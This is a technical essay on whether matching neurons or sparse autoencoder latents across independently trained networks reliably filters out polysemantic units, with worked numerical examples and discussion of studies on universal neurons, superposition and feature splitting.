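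A stricter rule would also require a neuron's two partners to match each other. The partners of $f + g$ are neurons for $g$ and $f$, which are uncorrelated, so this rule rejects the mixed neuron immediately. It is at least as strict as any number of ordinary rounds, because three neurons that all match each other always survive those rounds. But it also rejects the three single-feature neurons in the table. For example, the partners of $h$ are two mixed neurons that correlate at only 0.5. And it still keeps the mixed neuron in the earlier example, where both of its partners can be neurons for $f$.

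### A fresh network in each round

Another way to repeat the test is to keep working on the first network's neurons but train a new comparison network for each round. Suppose that the first network has 900 polysemantic and 100 monosemantic neurons, and that 2 percent of the polysemantic neurons and 60 percent of the monosemantic ones pass each round:

| Rounds | Polysemantic neurons left | Monosemantic neurons left | Polysemantic share |
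|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 18 | 60 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 36 | 1% |

Monosemantic neurons are 30 times as likely to pass as polysemantic ones, so each round reduces the ratio of polysemantic to monosemantic neurons by a factor of 30. But two rounds also remove nearly two-thirds of the monosemantic neurons, and a third round would leave only 22 of them.

This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, so that a polysemantic neuron that passed the first round has the same 2 percent chance of passing the second as any other. But if the data lead every network to learn some of the same mixtures, certain polysemantic neurons will match every time.

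Suppose that 9 polysemantic and 50 monosemantic neurons match in every network, while the others match just often enough to give the same totals after one round. The first round again leaves 18 polysemantic and 60 monosemantic neurons. The second leaves about 9 and 52, so the polysemantic share is 15 percent. The share stays near 15 percent in further rounds, because 9 of the 59 neurons that always match are polysemantic.

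A researcher could distinguish these two cases without scoring any neurons, by counting how many of the 78 neurons that pass the first round also pass the second. About 47 percent would pass again in the first case, compared with 78 percent in the second. But this count wouldn't show how many of the permanent survivors were polysemantic.

#### Alternatives to more rounds

Repeated rounds help only to the extent that single-feature neurons pass more often than mixed ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 features spread at random over 1,000 neurons, with a minimum correlation of 0.6, 74 percent of single-feature neurons pass a comparison with one other network, but so do 60 percent of neurons with two features. Requiring a match in each of ten networks keeps only about 17 single-feature neurons and one mixed neuron. Raising the minimum correlation to 0.75 works far better, because a single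 comparison then removes almost all the mixed neurons and keeps 135 single-feature ones.

Requiring a match in every network is also wasteful, because one unlucky comparison can remove a neuron. If one-to-one assignment removed the sixth face filter in the example from Li and colleagues, the filter would stay removed even if every later network had six face filters.

A looser rule is to compare every neuron with four networks and keep those that match in at least two. If the pass rates are again 2 and 60 percent and the results are independent, this keeps about 2 polysemantic and 82 monosemantic neurons. The polysemantic share is 2.5 percent rather than 1 percent, but more than twice as many monosemantic neurons remain as after two successive rounds.

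### Whether the same neurons match every time

The available data favour the case in which many of the same neurons match in every network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports how much a neuron's best match varies between models. For each neuron in GPT-2 medium, the researchers took the best correlation in each of four comparison models and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The average difference was 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal neurons.

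The figure for all neurons is not very informative because most neurons have no good match in any of the models, so their four correlations are all low and can't differ much. The figure for universal neurons has a different problem. The researchers selected these neurons for a high average correlation across the same four models, which excludes most neurons that match in only one or two of them.

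Even with this selection, independent results would produce a difference much larger than 0.105. Suppose that a monosemantic neuron has a 60 percent chance of a match in each model, and that its best correlation is 0.8 with a match and 0.3 without. If the baseline is 0.15, the neuron needs a match in at least three of the four models to count as universal. About 73 percent of qualifying neurons would match in exactly three models, for a difference of 0.5, and the rest would match in all four, for a difference of 0. The average would be about 0.36, more than three times what the researchers measured.

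Further rounds would then do much the same as a higher threshold. If each universal neuron's correlations are normally distributed across models, an average difference of 0.105 between the highest and lowest of four correlations implies a standard deviation of about 0.05. The lowest of ten correlations would typically be 0.08 below the neuron's average, and the lowest of a hundred would be 0.13 below it. So raising the threshold by 0.13 would remove roughly the same neurons as requiring a match in a hundred networks, with far less work.

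But an average can hide a minority of neurons that behave differently. If 5 percent of the universal neurons had a difference of 0.6 and the others had 0.08, the average would still be about 0.105. If those 5 percent included many of the polysemantic neurons, repeated rounds might be an efficient way to remove them. The researchers plotted the highest and lowest correlation for every neuron, but did not examine whether neurons with a large difference between the two respond to more unrelated things.

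Nandan and colleagues have the data for a more direct test. Their four sets of universal neurons, one for each comparison model, average about 2,100 neurons at the latest checkpoint, but Nandan and colleagues do not report how many neurons belong to two, three or all four sets. Those counts would show how many neurons each additional network removes, without any new training.

### Adding a third model family

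Matching neurons against a third network of a different kind is a harder test than matching them against another seed. Dravid and colleagues effectively ran a second round when they extended their comparisons from two model families to three and kept only the neurons in the hub model that had matches in both of the others.

For language models, the study combined Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 at four sizes, and OPT, Pythia and GPT-2 at three. For image models, it combined a diffusion model and OpenCLIP with either the recognition model Pixio, at five sizes, or DINOv2, at three. The number of neurons that matched in all three families again grew more slowly than model size. The study only plots these numbers on a graph, and doesn't state what proportion of the two-family matches failed to match in the third family.

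The researchers also did not test whether the neurons that passed the second comparison were less polysemantic. Their output kurtosis results for Pythia and GPT-5.4's verdicts on OpenCLIP both cover neurons matched between two families, whether or not those neurons also matched in a third.

They used a language model to label some of the neurons that matched in three language families, but they prompted it to summarize "the concept the neuron responds to" in fewer than ten words. This assumes that each neuron has one concept, so the labels are poor evidence that it does. They also did not compare these neurons with neurons that matched in only two families.

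The researchers also did not compare Pythia with Qwen2.5. The procedure therefore would not remove an OPT neuron that matched an $f$ neuron in one and a $g$ neuron in the other, as the mixed neuron did in the three-network example.

A third family should at least remove purely accidental matches. Suppose 100 of a model's 40,000 neurons match by accident in each of two comparisons, about the most the researchers found with shuffled activations. If the accidents are independent, the expected number of neurons that match by accident in both is $100 \times 100 / 40{,}000$, or 0.25. But this gain is small if real matches far outnumber accidental ones.

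Beyond that, the capacity model of Dravid and colleagues gives little reason to expect a third family to help. It assumes that each feature has about the same isolation score in every network, so a neuron that matches in one should match in all, even if the match is weak, as in the earlier pair with a correlation of only 0.09. If a third family removes many neurons, this would suggest that the families rank or isolate features differently, and the removed neurons could be clean.

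This could be settled without new models. GPT-5.4 could judge two groups of diffusion neurons, one that matched in OpenCLIP alone and one that matched in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2. A clearly higher share of monosemantic neurons in the second group would show that the second round of matching improved the filtering.

### Retraining between rounds

So far, removing a neuron has only meant leaving it out of the next comparison. A researcher could instead delete the unmatched neurons from both networks and continue training. The remaining neurons' activations would then change, so the argument that a second round on the same two networks removes nothing would no longer apply.

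However, retraining could easily make the remaining neurons more polysemantic. In GPT-2 medium, for example, only about 1 percent of neurons are universal. If the others carried features that the network needs, training would push the remaining neurons to represent those features too. By the earlier collision formula, reducing 1,000 neurons to 100 would raise the expected number of colliding pairs among 1,000 features from about 500 to about 5,000.

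Under the capacity model, repeated deletion and retraining would leave almost nothing. With the same settings as before, a network of 10,000 neurons has about 71 matchable ones. If those 71 become the whole network and it allocates its capacity again, only about 7 are matchable, and the next round leaves 2 or 3. These exact numbers aren't credible, because the model is too crude for such small networks, but the decline doesn't depend on them, since each deletion leaves less capacity for isolating features.

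The survivors might change less than this if the deleted neurons hardly mattered, as Nandan and colleagues found when they switched off the non-universal neurons, all together or one layer at a time. If that result holds up, there would be little pressure on the survivors to take over other features. The survivors would then stay much the same, so a second round would probably remove few of them.

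Matches after retraining would also be weaker evidence, because the two networks would no longer be independent. They would start the second round with neurons that already correspond. If training assigns a new feature to whichever neuron already responds to it most, that feature may well go to corresponding neurons in both networks. Those neurons would gain the same second meaning and still match.

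One alternative is to keep the matched neurons fixed and replace the unmatched ones with randomly initialized neurons. The network would stay the same size, and features that had shared a neuron might each get their own in the next round. But if the network represents more features than it has neurons, some of the new neurons would have to be polysemantic too.

Any experiment with retraining would need a control, because ordinary training also changes which neurons match. In the models that Nandan and colleagues studied, more than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal after one interval between checkpoints, and only slightly fewer were after two. If each interval had removed a random fifth of the neurons, only 64 percent would have remained after two, so most of the turnover probably involves neurons near the threshold. The control would be copies of the same networks, trained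 for the same number of additional steps with nothing deleted.

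## Polysemantic neurons that match anyway

A polysemantic neuron can pass the filter in two ways. It may share its main feature with a neuron in the other network while its rarer features differ, or each network may have a neuron that responds to the same set of unrelated features. Stricter matching can filter out some neurons of the first kind but none of the second.

### A common feature and a rare one

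Suppose two neurons in different networks both fire on a feature that occurs in 1 percent of tokens. Each also fires, equally strongly, on a private feature that occurs in 0.1 percent of tokens, and all three features are independent. A feature that is on with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the shared feature contributes 0.0099 to each neuron's variance and the private one about 0.0010. The isolation score $s$ is therefore about 9.9, and the formula $s/(1+s)$ gives a correlation of 0.91. The pair easily passes a threshold of 0.5, even though about one in eleven of each neuron's firings comes from its private feature. If one of the neurons fires only on the shared feature, the correlation rises to 0.95.

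A minimum correlation limits how often a neuron fires on other things, but not how many other things there are. With the same shared feature, and equally strong firings throughout, two equally mixed neurons can have about this much private activity and still match:

| Minimum correlation | Private firings allowed, as a share of all tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.33% |
| 0.9 | 0.11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05% |
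| 0.99 | 0.01% |

At a threshold of 0.75, each neuron could have three private features that each occur in 0.1 percent of tokens, or about 33 that each occur in 0.01 percent.

The strength of the activations matters more than their frequency, because variance grows with the square of the strength. If the neurons in the first example respond half as strongly to their private features, the correlation rises from 0.91 to 0.98. If they respond three times as strongly, it falls to 0.52. The filter is therefore most likely to miss weak second meanings, which also never appear among a neuron's top examples. GPT-5.4 judged matched neurons from their top 20 images, so it had little chance of detecting these weak meanings.

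A rare feature can also dominate the correlation if neurons respond to it strongly enough. Suppose that every passage is 1,000 tokens long and begins with a special marker, and that two neurons fire at strength 10 on the marker. Each neuron also fires at strength 1 on a private feature, which appears in 1 percent of tokens. The marker then contributes a variance of about 0.1, and the private feature only about 0.01. The correlation is again 0.91, although ten out of eleven of each neuron's firings now come from its private feature.

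This may matter in practice, because *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* mentions 105 universal neurons that respond to such a marker. Recalculating the correlations without the first token of each passage would show whether any of these neurons match only for this reason.

### Near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2

Those 105 neurons are an extreme case of the near-duplicates that the GPT-2 researchers found among universal neurons. The researchers suggest that near-duplicates might differ in their rarer features, which is one of five explanations they offer for them. If they do, many universal neurons are polysemantic in the way that a correlation can't detect.

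One is that the training penalty on large weights encourages a network to spread a computation over several neurons. However, splitting a neuron that sets negative values to zero doesn't reduce the penalty. Two copies with every weight and bias divided by $\sqrt{2}$ have the same total output and total penalty as the original. This is only approximately true for GPT-2, whose nonlinear function is slightly smoother, but it suggests that the penalty allows duplicates without doing much to encourage them.

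Dropout is also a weak explanation for the duplicates. In these models it acts on the output of the whole layer, so a spare neuron would not protect the network from losing the original. The duplicates could be leftovers that were useful earlier in training. Finally, each one might estimate the same feature with its own errors, which partly cancel when later layers add the estimates together.

The near-duplicates' weights fit both the rare-feature and independent-errors explanations, but neurons that respond to a single word provide some more direct evidence. A common word can have four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalised and whether a space comes before it, and some near-duplicates respond differently to these variants. So near-duplicates do differ in their details, but here the details are versions of the same word, and a neuron would not normally be called polysemantic for firing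 on both "on" and "On".

To decide between the two explanations, researchers could rank tokens by the difference between the activations of two near-duplicate neurons. If the neurons have different rare features, the top of the ranking should contain recognisable groups, such as chemical names or closing brackets. If they differ only because of independent errors, it should mostly contain borderline cases of the feature they share.

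### Detecting rare second meanings

Raising the threshold, the simplest remedy, is unreliable because a second meaning and ordinary noise both lower the correlation, and the correlation alone can't distinguish them. Two clean French neurons correlate at $1/1.2$, or 0.83, if each one's activations include independent random variation with a fifth of the variance of the French signal. A threshold of 0.9 would reject them but keep the polysemantic neurons in the first example, which correlate at 0.91.

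Looking at where a matched pair disagrees is more informative. If the two neurons' activations are scaled to agree on the shared feature, subtracting the second from the first removes most of that feature. The largest remaining values come from inputs that activate only the first neuron, even if they activate it too weakly to appear among its top examples. The second network would then help reveal a neuron's other meanings as well as determine whether the neuron passes the filter.

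A related test leaves out every input that contains the shared feature and compares the neurons on the rest. For a pair of French neurons, this means removing all French text. There are three possible results:

| Matched neurons | Firing on the remaining inputs | Correlation on those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | Almost none | Not informative |
| Same main feature, different rare ones | Some | About 0 |
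| Same mixture of features | Some | High |

The test has to measure both how much the neurons still fire and how well they correlate, because two nearly silent neurons could have any correlation. Someone also has to check the remaining firings by hand, because a French name in an English sentence would count as a second meaning if the test removed only passages written in French.

Researchers could also calculate a separate correlation for each kind of text. Suppose that one neuron's private feature occurs only in legal documents, which make up 1 percent of the data. If that feature occurs in 0.1 percent of all tokens, it occurs in 10 percent of legal tokens. If the other neuron's private feature never occurs in legal text, the two neurons' correlation is only 0.31 in legal text, compared with 0.91 overall. Using the lowest correlation across kinds of text would expose the mismatch, as long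 as the test excludes kinds of text on which both neurons are inactive. But this works only if the data include the kind of text where the private feature is concentrated.

### When the data determine the mixture

None of these remedies rejects a pair of neurons that respond to the same mixture of features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) recognised this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They noted that researchers could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing models if those neurons grouped features at random, but concluded from their experiments that the grouping depends strongly on which features occur together.

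Their toy networks compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Two features that share a direction interfere, because activating one also partly activates the reconstruction of the other. Negative interference is harmless if only one of the features is present, because the output function sets negative values to zero. The networks can therefore give opposite directions to two features that never occur together without adding much reconstruction error.

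The experiments mostly followed this logic. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions, while those that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room, so that they did not interfere. With less room they ended up side by side, and with even less they merged into a single direction representing both.

How often a feature occurs also affects how the network represents it. Five equally common features in two dimensions formed a pentagon, but when one became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found that features of similar importance were more likely to share space. All of these properties come from the data and the task, which are the same for networks that differ only in their seed.

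However, the data can restrict which features share without determining the exact pairs. Four equally common, independent features can form two pairs in three ways, and the data favours none of them. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network on two sets of ten features, with the features in each set always occurring together. With ten dimensions, the network kept the features within each set almost perpendicular, so any sharing had to be between the sets.

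Suppose ten neurons each held one feature from each set, with the pairs otherwise random. Two networks would share one pair in ten on average, compared with about one in 19 if each feature could pair with any of the other 19. Co-occurrence would exclude almost half of the possible partners, but on average nine out of ten mixtures would still differ between the networks.

Features in language probably have far more possible partners than this. For example, two different two-word phrases never occur in the same place, so each phrase could be paired with an enormous number of others. Mutual exclusion alone therefore can't make two networks pair the same features, although pairing only features of similar importance and frequency would narrow the options.

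The toy results also don't transfer directly to neurons, because the compressed layer, like that of the small autoencoder described earlier, has no nonlinear function. If a neuron set negative values to zero and two features pushed it in opposite directions, it would respond to only one of them and would look monosemantic. Two features that both activate such a neuron must push it in the same direction, which training avoided for features that never occur together. We therefore can't tell from these experiments which features will share a neuron in a language model.

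#### Mixtures of related features

Features that often occur together can also share space because the overlap is useful. Prieto and colleagues trained toy networks on the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia text, leaving out words such as "the". Overlap between "December" and "Christmas" improved the result because "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Related words formed clusters when the networks compressed the 10,000 words into 200 numbers. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers, but returned when training penalised large weights.

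The penalty has this effect because the two solutions need different amounts of weight. Keeping $d$ features distinct and filtering out the interference takes a total squared weight of about $d$, while exploiting the features' correlations in $m$ dimensions takes only about $m$. Language models such as GPT-2 are also trained with a penalty on large weights, so they may have some shared mixtures of this kind.

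It is debatable whether such a mixture is a failure of the filter. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons, such as one that fires on dice and poetry, from faceted neurons, which respond to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. They admit the distinction is subjective. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together from features that share them because of genuine structure in the data. In one of its examples, features of a hand game interfere with one another, as do features of a coin, but the two sets do not interfere with each other.

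If the data mainly lead different networks to combine the same related features, most of the matching neurons that look polysemantic will be faceted. The filter would be much less useful if the networks also tended to combine the same unrelated features.

### Unrelated features that overlap in two language models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders to find feature directions in each model, and measured the interference between two features as the cosine of the angle between their directions. To measure how related the features were, they had a language model write a short description of each and compared the descriptions using text embeddings, which turn similar texts into similar vectors.

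Gong and colleagues found many pairs of features with apparently unrelated descriptions that overlapped in both models. One pair combines locations with data types in programming languages. The shared pairs also helped predict effects in larger models from other families, though how much they helped varied by feature category. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that polysemanticity is just an accident of training.

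This is the best evidence that language models share some mixtures of unrelated features, but it concerns directions, not matched neurons. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.4 might share a single neuron, on which each has a weight of 0.63, and otherwise use different ones. They might instead overlap slightly on each of 500 neurons, which would contribute an average of 0.0008 each to the cosine. The first case produces a clearly polysemantic neuron, while the second may not. Even if both networks have a neuron that responds to the same two features, those neurons may differ in their other features and fail to match.

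The cosine also ignores how often the features occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that features that are never active at the same time do not effectively interfere on the data, whatever the angle between them. A large cosine therefore need not mean that one feature disturbs the other in normal use. This matters less for the filter, because a neuron can be polysemantic even if its features never occur together.

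Whether two features count as "unrelated" also depends on their written descriptions, which can miss a relationship. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for less obvious relationships in 459,229 shared pairs, and at least one model found one in 27.7 percent. Some of these relationships are between words, not ideas. In one pair, one feature responds to playing cards and the other to economic studies, apparently because an economist is called Card. A neuron that fires on both has two meanings to a human reader, but there is an obvious reason for a network to combine them, because it receives the same string of letters.

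The two judges gave the same answer for 81 percent of pairs, but this overstates their agreement because both answered "unrelated" most of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement was only 0.41 for Pythia and 0.22 for GPT-2, where 1 is perfect. Gong and colleagues suggest a relationship that both judges missed, between Beethoven and frustration, since he went deaf late in life.

They therefore ran a second test on 3,800 overlapping pairs. A language model compared each with a pair that had similarly unrelated descriptions but much less overlap, and chose the overlapping pair as more related 64.3 percent of the time. If the comparison pairs were never related, and the model always recognised a real relationship and guessed when there was none, about 29 percent of the overlapping pairs would be related. This is close to the 27.7 percent from the first test, although the two tests used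 somewhat different pairs. About 70 percent would then have no relationship that the judges could find, which is a better reason to worry about the filter than the total number of pairs.

The total is hard to interpret because a single autoencoder of the size used here, 32,768 units, has about 537 million possible pairs. Calculating the fraction of mixtures two models share would also require the number of overlapping pairs in each model and the number expected to coincide by chance. The criterion for calling two pairs the same was also fairly loose, requiring a similarity of only 0.5 between their descriptions. In addition, retraining a sparse autoencoder can produce different units.

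### How many shared mixtures would defeat the filter

Take the earlier example of a network with 900 polysemantic and 100 monosemantic neurons, where 60 of the monosemantic ones pass. Suppose that polysemantic neurons pass only if the other network has the same mixture:

| Polysemantic neurons with a shared mixture | Polysemantic neurons that pass | Polysemantic share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
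| 0.1% | 0.9 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 9 | 13% |
| 6.7% | 60 | 50% |
| 60% | 540 | 90% |

The filter stops helping only when the networks share 60 percent of mixtures, because both kinds of neuron then pass equally often. But even when they share only one in 15 mixtures, half of the neurons that pass are polysemantic. If every polysemantic neuron had two features, and each feature had $L$ equally good partners given the data, two networks would pair a feature with the same partner with probability $1/L$. Keeping the polysemantic share of the neurons that pass below 10 percent would then require at least 135 equally good partners for each feature.

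Stricter filters are even more vulnerable to shared mixtures. Only about 1.3 percent of GPT-2 medium's neurons are universal. If 90 percent of the network's neurons were polysemantic, about 0.7 percent of those polysemantic neurons could make up half of the universal ones. A low pass rate is therefore no evidence that the neurons that pass are monosemantic, because they may include the mixtures that recur most reliably across networks.

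Nobody appears to have measured the shared fraction on neurons. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared the arrangement of class directions in the toy classifiers described earlier, and Gong and colleagues compared directions found by autoencoders. Gong and colleagues also counted how many groups of features are strongly connected to each neuron in their two small models. More than a third of the neurons with any strong connection were connected to only one or two groups. The same method could list the features for each neuron in a matched pair and show how often both lists contain the same unrelated features. Two networks that differ only in their seed would be the best place to start, because they are the most likely to share mixtures.

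Matching against a much wider network might remove some shared mixtures without anyone having to identify them. In one working definition that Elhage and colleagues consider, a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. If a wider network has separate neurons for two features that a smaller one combines equally, the mixed neuron correlates at only 0.71 with each and fails at a threshold of 0.75. But if one feature supplies 90 percent of the mixed neuron's variance, the correlation with that feature's neuron is 0.95, and the mixed neuron still passes. The 2026 Rosetta study paired models of similar size, so it did not test whether matching against a wider network removes shared mixtures.

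## Single-meaning features that fail to match

The filter also makes the opposite error and discards neurons that respond to only one feature. In an earlier example, a threshold of 0.75 removed most of the clean neurons because the other network had combined their features with other features. But clean neurons can fail to match even when neither network has any polysemantic neurons.

### Features divided differently

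In the earlier case, one network has six neurons for faces and another has five. If all eleven respond to every face, a minimum correlation threshold keeps them all. One is left out only if each neuron can be matched just once.

The networks might instead divide the faces by angle, from left profile to right profile, with each of the six neurons in one network covering a sixth of the range and each of the five in the other covering a fifth. If faces are rare and every angle is equally common, the correlation between two neurons is roughly the overlap between their ranges divided by the geometric mean of the ranges' widths. The best correlations of the six neurons, from left to right, are then 0.91, 0.73, 0.55, 0.55, 0.73 and 0.91. A threshold of 0.75 discards seven of the eleven neurons, although each has a single narrow meaning and the two networks cover exactly the same faces.

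Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give a general formula for the units of sparse autoencoders, and it applies to neurons too. If one network represents a feature with a single unit and another splits it into parts that never overlap, the single unit's correlation with part $i$ is

$$\sqrt{m_i / m},$$

where $m_i/m$ is the part's share of the unit's average squared activation. (The formula leaves out the means, which matters little if the feature is rare.) If one network has an "athlete" neuron and the other has a neuron for each of four equally common sports, the correlations are all 0.5.

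A milder version occurs when a general neuron does not fire on inputs where a more specific one does. For example, a neuron for words that begin with L might not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own neuron. If such exceptions account for a fifth of the squared activation, the same formula gives a correlation of 0.89 with a neuron that has no exceptions.

A split feature and a polysemantic neuron can produce the same correlations. If a neuron represents one feature and the other network splits that feature equally between two neurons, the first neuron correlates at 0.71 with each of them. A neuron that mixes two unrelated features equally also correlates at 0.71 with a single-meaning neuron for either feature. In both cases the neuron equals the sum of two neurons in the other network, so telling the cases apart requires checking whether those two neurons represent parts of one broad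 feature or two unrelated features.

### Rotated and rare features

Two networks can also hold the same features along different axes. Take two independent features $f$ and $g$ with equal variance. Network A has one neuron for each. Network B has the same features rotated by 45 degrees:

$$b_1 = \frac{f+g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{g-f}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The two networks carry the same information, since $f = (b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $g = (b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$. (Adding a constant to $b_2$ would keep it above zero, so the nonlinearity wouldn't erase anything, and all correlations would stay the same.) Yet none of the four neurons has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other network.

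A threshold of 0.75 therefore discards all four neurons, and a threshold of 0.7 keeps all four. No threshold can keep the clean pair and discard the mixed pair, because correlation is symmetric and each clean neuron has the same score as its mixed partner. Comparing more networks would help only if they tended to use the same axes as A.

Other features may be so rare that only one of the two networks isolates them. In the capacity model of Dravid and colleagues, features ranked below a cutoff are not isolated, and small random differences in training could determine which features near the cutoff are. Suppose 1,000 rare features are equally useful and each network can dedicate a neuron to each of only 100 of them. If the two sets of 100 are independent, they will share about 10 features, and the filter will discard about 90 of each network's 100 single-meaning neurons.

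### Matching latents instead of neurons

Rotation hides features from a comparison of single neurons, but not from a method that can look along other directions. The most common such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which takes a layer's activations $h$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the SAE's latents, which usually far outnumber the neurons. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ towards $h$, while the function $\sigma$ or a penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given input. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

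In the rotated example, an ideal SAE would find $f$ and $g$ in both networks, and the latents would match perfectly. Longon and colleagues prove more generally that the recovered features correspond one to one, with a correlation of 1, if the features are sparse enough, each network mixes them in a sufficiently well-behaved way, and the recovery method is exact. Real SAEs are not exact, so experiments are needed to measure how much they help.

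In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer language models that differed only in their random seeds. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each model's 512 neurons and matched every latent in the first SAE to the most similar latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72 for the latents, compared with 0.46 when they matched the neurons in the same way.

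By the earlier formula for two equally isolated units, a typical latent shared about 72 percent of its variance with its counterpart, while a typical neuron shared only 46 percent. A threshold of 0.75 would still have discarded more than half of the latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the poorly matched latents reflect either features that the two SAEs split differently or features that only one of the models learned. They also don't think their latents are completely monosemantic, because some polysemanticity could go unnoticed in weak activations.

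"Towards Monosemanticity" shows features splitting by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model. With 512 latents, one latent fired on text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did: one fired more on letters, one more on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. All of these are reasonable features, but a filter that compared the smallest SAE with the largest might well have discarded them all.

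Later studies mostly agree that latents match better than neurons. Longon and colleagues found this in the deep layers of the image classifiers they compared. In an intermediate layer, latents still matched better than neurons in a vision transformer, but worse in ResNet50. They suggest that the intermediate layer's features are simple enough that neurons already represent them cleanly, in which case the SAE only adds errors.

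Errors matter even more when both sides of a comparison go through an SAE. Predicting one network's latents from the other's by linear regression usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Longon and colleagues also acknowledge that an SAE might construct new representations instead of recovering the network's own. If so, better matches would be weaker evidence of shared features.

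Liu and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using small networks whose features they knew. Compression made the raw activations of two such networks less similar, but similarity stayed near its maximum when the researchers replaced one network's raw activations with the features recovered from that network. It dropped only when compression made the features unrecoverable. So at least in these networks, the poor match between activations came entirely from how the networks encoded the features.

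#### Latents in different language models

Comparing latents across different language models requires more filtering. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent in one model with the most correlated latent in another, for example between two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Google's Gemma. They dropped pairs of latents that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. The remaining latents had similar geometric relationships to one another in both models, particularly in the middle layers.

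This supports the idea that different models share many features, but it can't show what fraction they share, because the researchers had removed the poor matches. Removing many-to-one pairs also discards the cases where one model splits a feature that the other keeps whole.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead trains a single SAE on activations from four language models, after translating them into a common space. On the same inputs, the sets of 32 most active latents in any two models had an overlap of about 0.6 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), which means about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was equally high for a fifth model that the SAE had not seen in training. Sharing one dictionary avoids the need to match latents across SAEs, but the overlap doesn't show that independent SAEs would have found the same latents, because the models had no others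 to use.

### Different latents from the same network

The strongest evidence against treating unmatched units as polysemantic comes from SAEs trained on a single network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the SAEs' starting weights. The network's features are the same for every SAE, so a failure to match can't mean that one network lacks a feature or mixes it differently.

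Since the SAEs read the same layer, Paulo and Belrose could compare latents by their weights, without running any text through the model. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity between encoder vectors, then did the same for decoder vectors. Two latents counted as a shared feature only if both pairings matched them and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

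On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42 percent. An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53 percent for what seems to be the same Pythia setup, so the exact figure may depend on details of the training runs. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour was already matched, gave almost the same result, so the one-to-one matching doesn't explain the low shares.

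Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. With nine in total, about 35 percent of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning. To measure this, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent from 40 examples across its whole range of activations. Using only the explanation, the language model then had to tell 100 texts that activated the latent from 100 that did not. A latent described as firing on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, where guessing would give 0.5. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words.

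Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, so it isn't typical. On average, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better scores. Matching therefore did select for interpretable latents, but it also discarded many of them.

The matching rule is strict, and other definitions of "the same feature" could give different results. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular decoder vectors, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Neuron studies usually compare activations, so the 30 percent figure does not predict how many neurons or latents would pass their tests.

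### Size, architecture and training

The share of matched latents depends heavily on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs on Pythia shared a smaller fraction of their latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-latent SAE from five seeds, and on average 93.3 percent of the latents matched between runs. That study used a looser matching rule, with a single one-to-one assignment and the same cosine threshold of 0.7, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

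Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for the effect of size that still assumes definite underlying features. They show mathematically that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, and the number of active latents is set appropriately, larger SAEs should recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. A feature that a small SAE finds should then reappear in larger ones.

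The tests used two text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 percent of the latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,000 latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents. Some broad features split into narrower ones and disappeared as the SAE grew, then reappeared alongside the narrower ones at still larger sizes.

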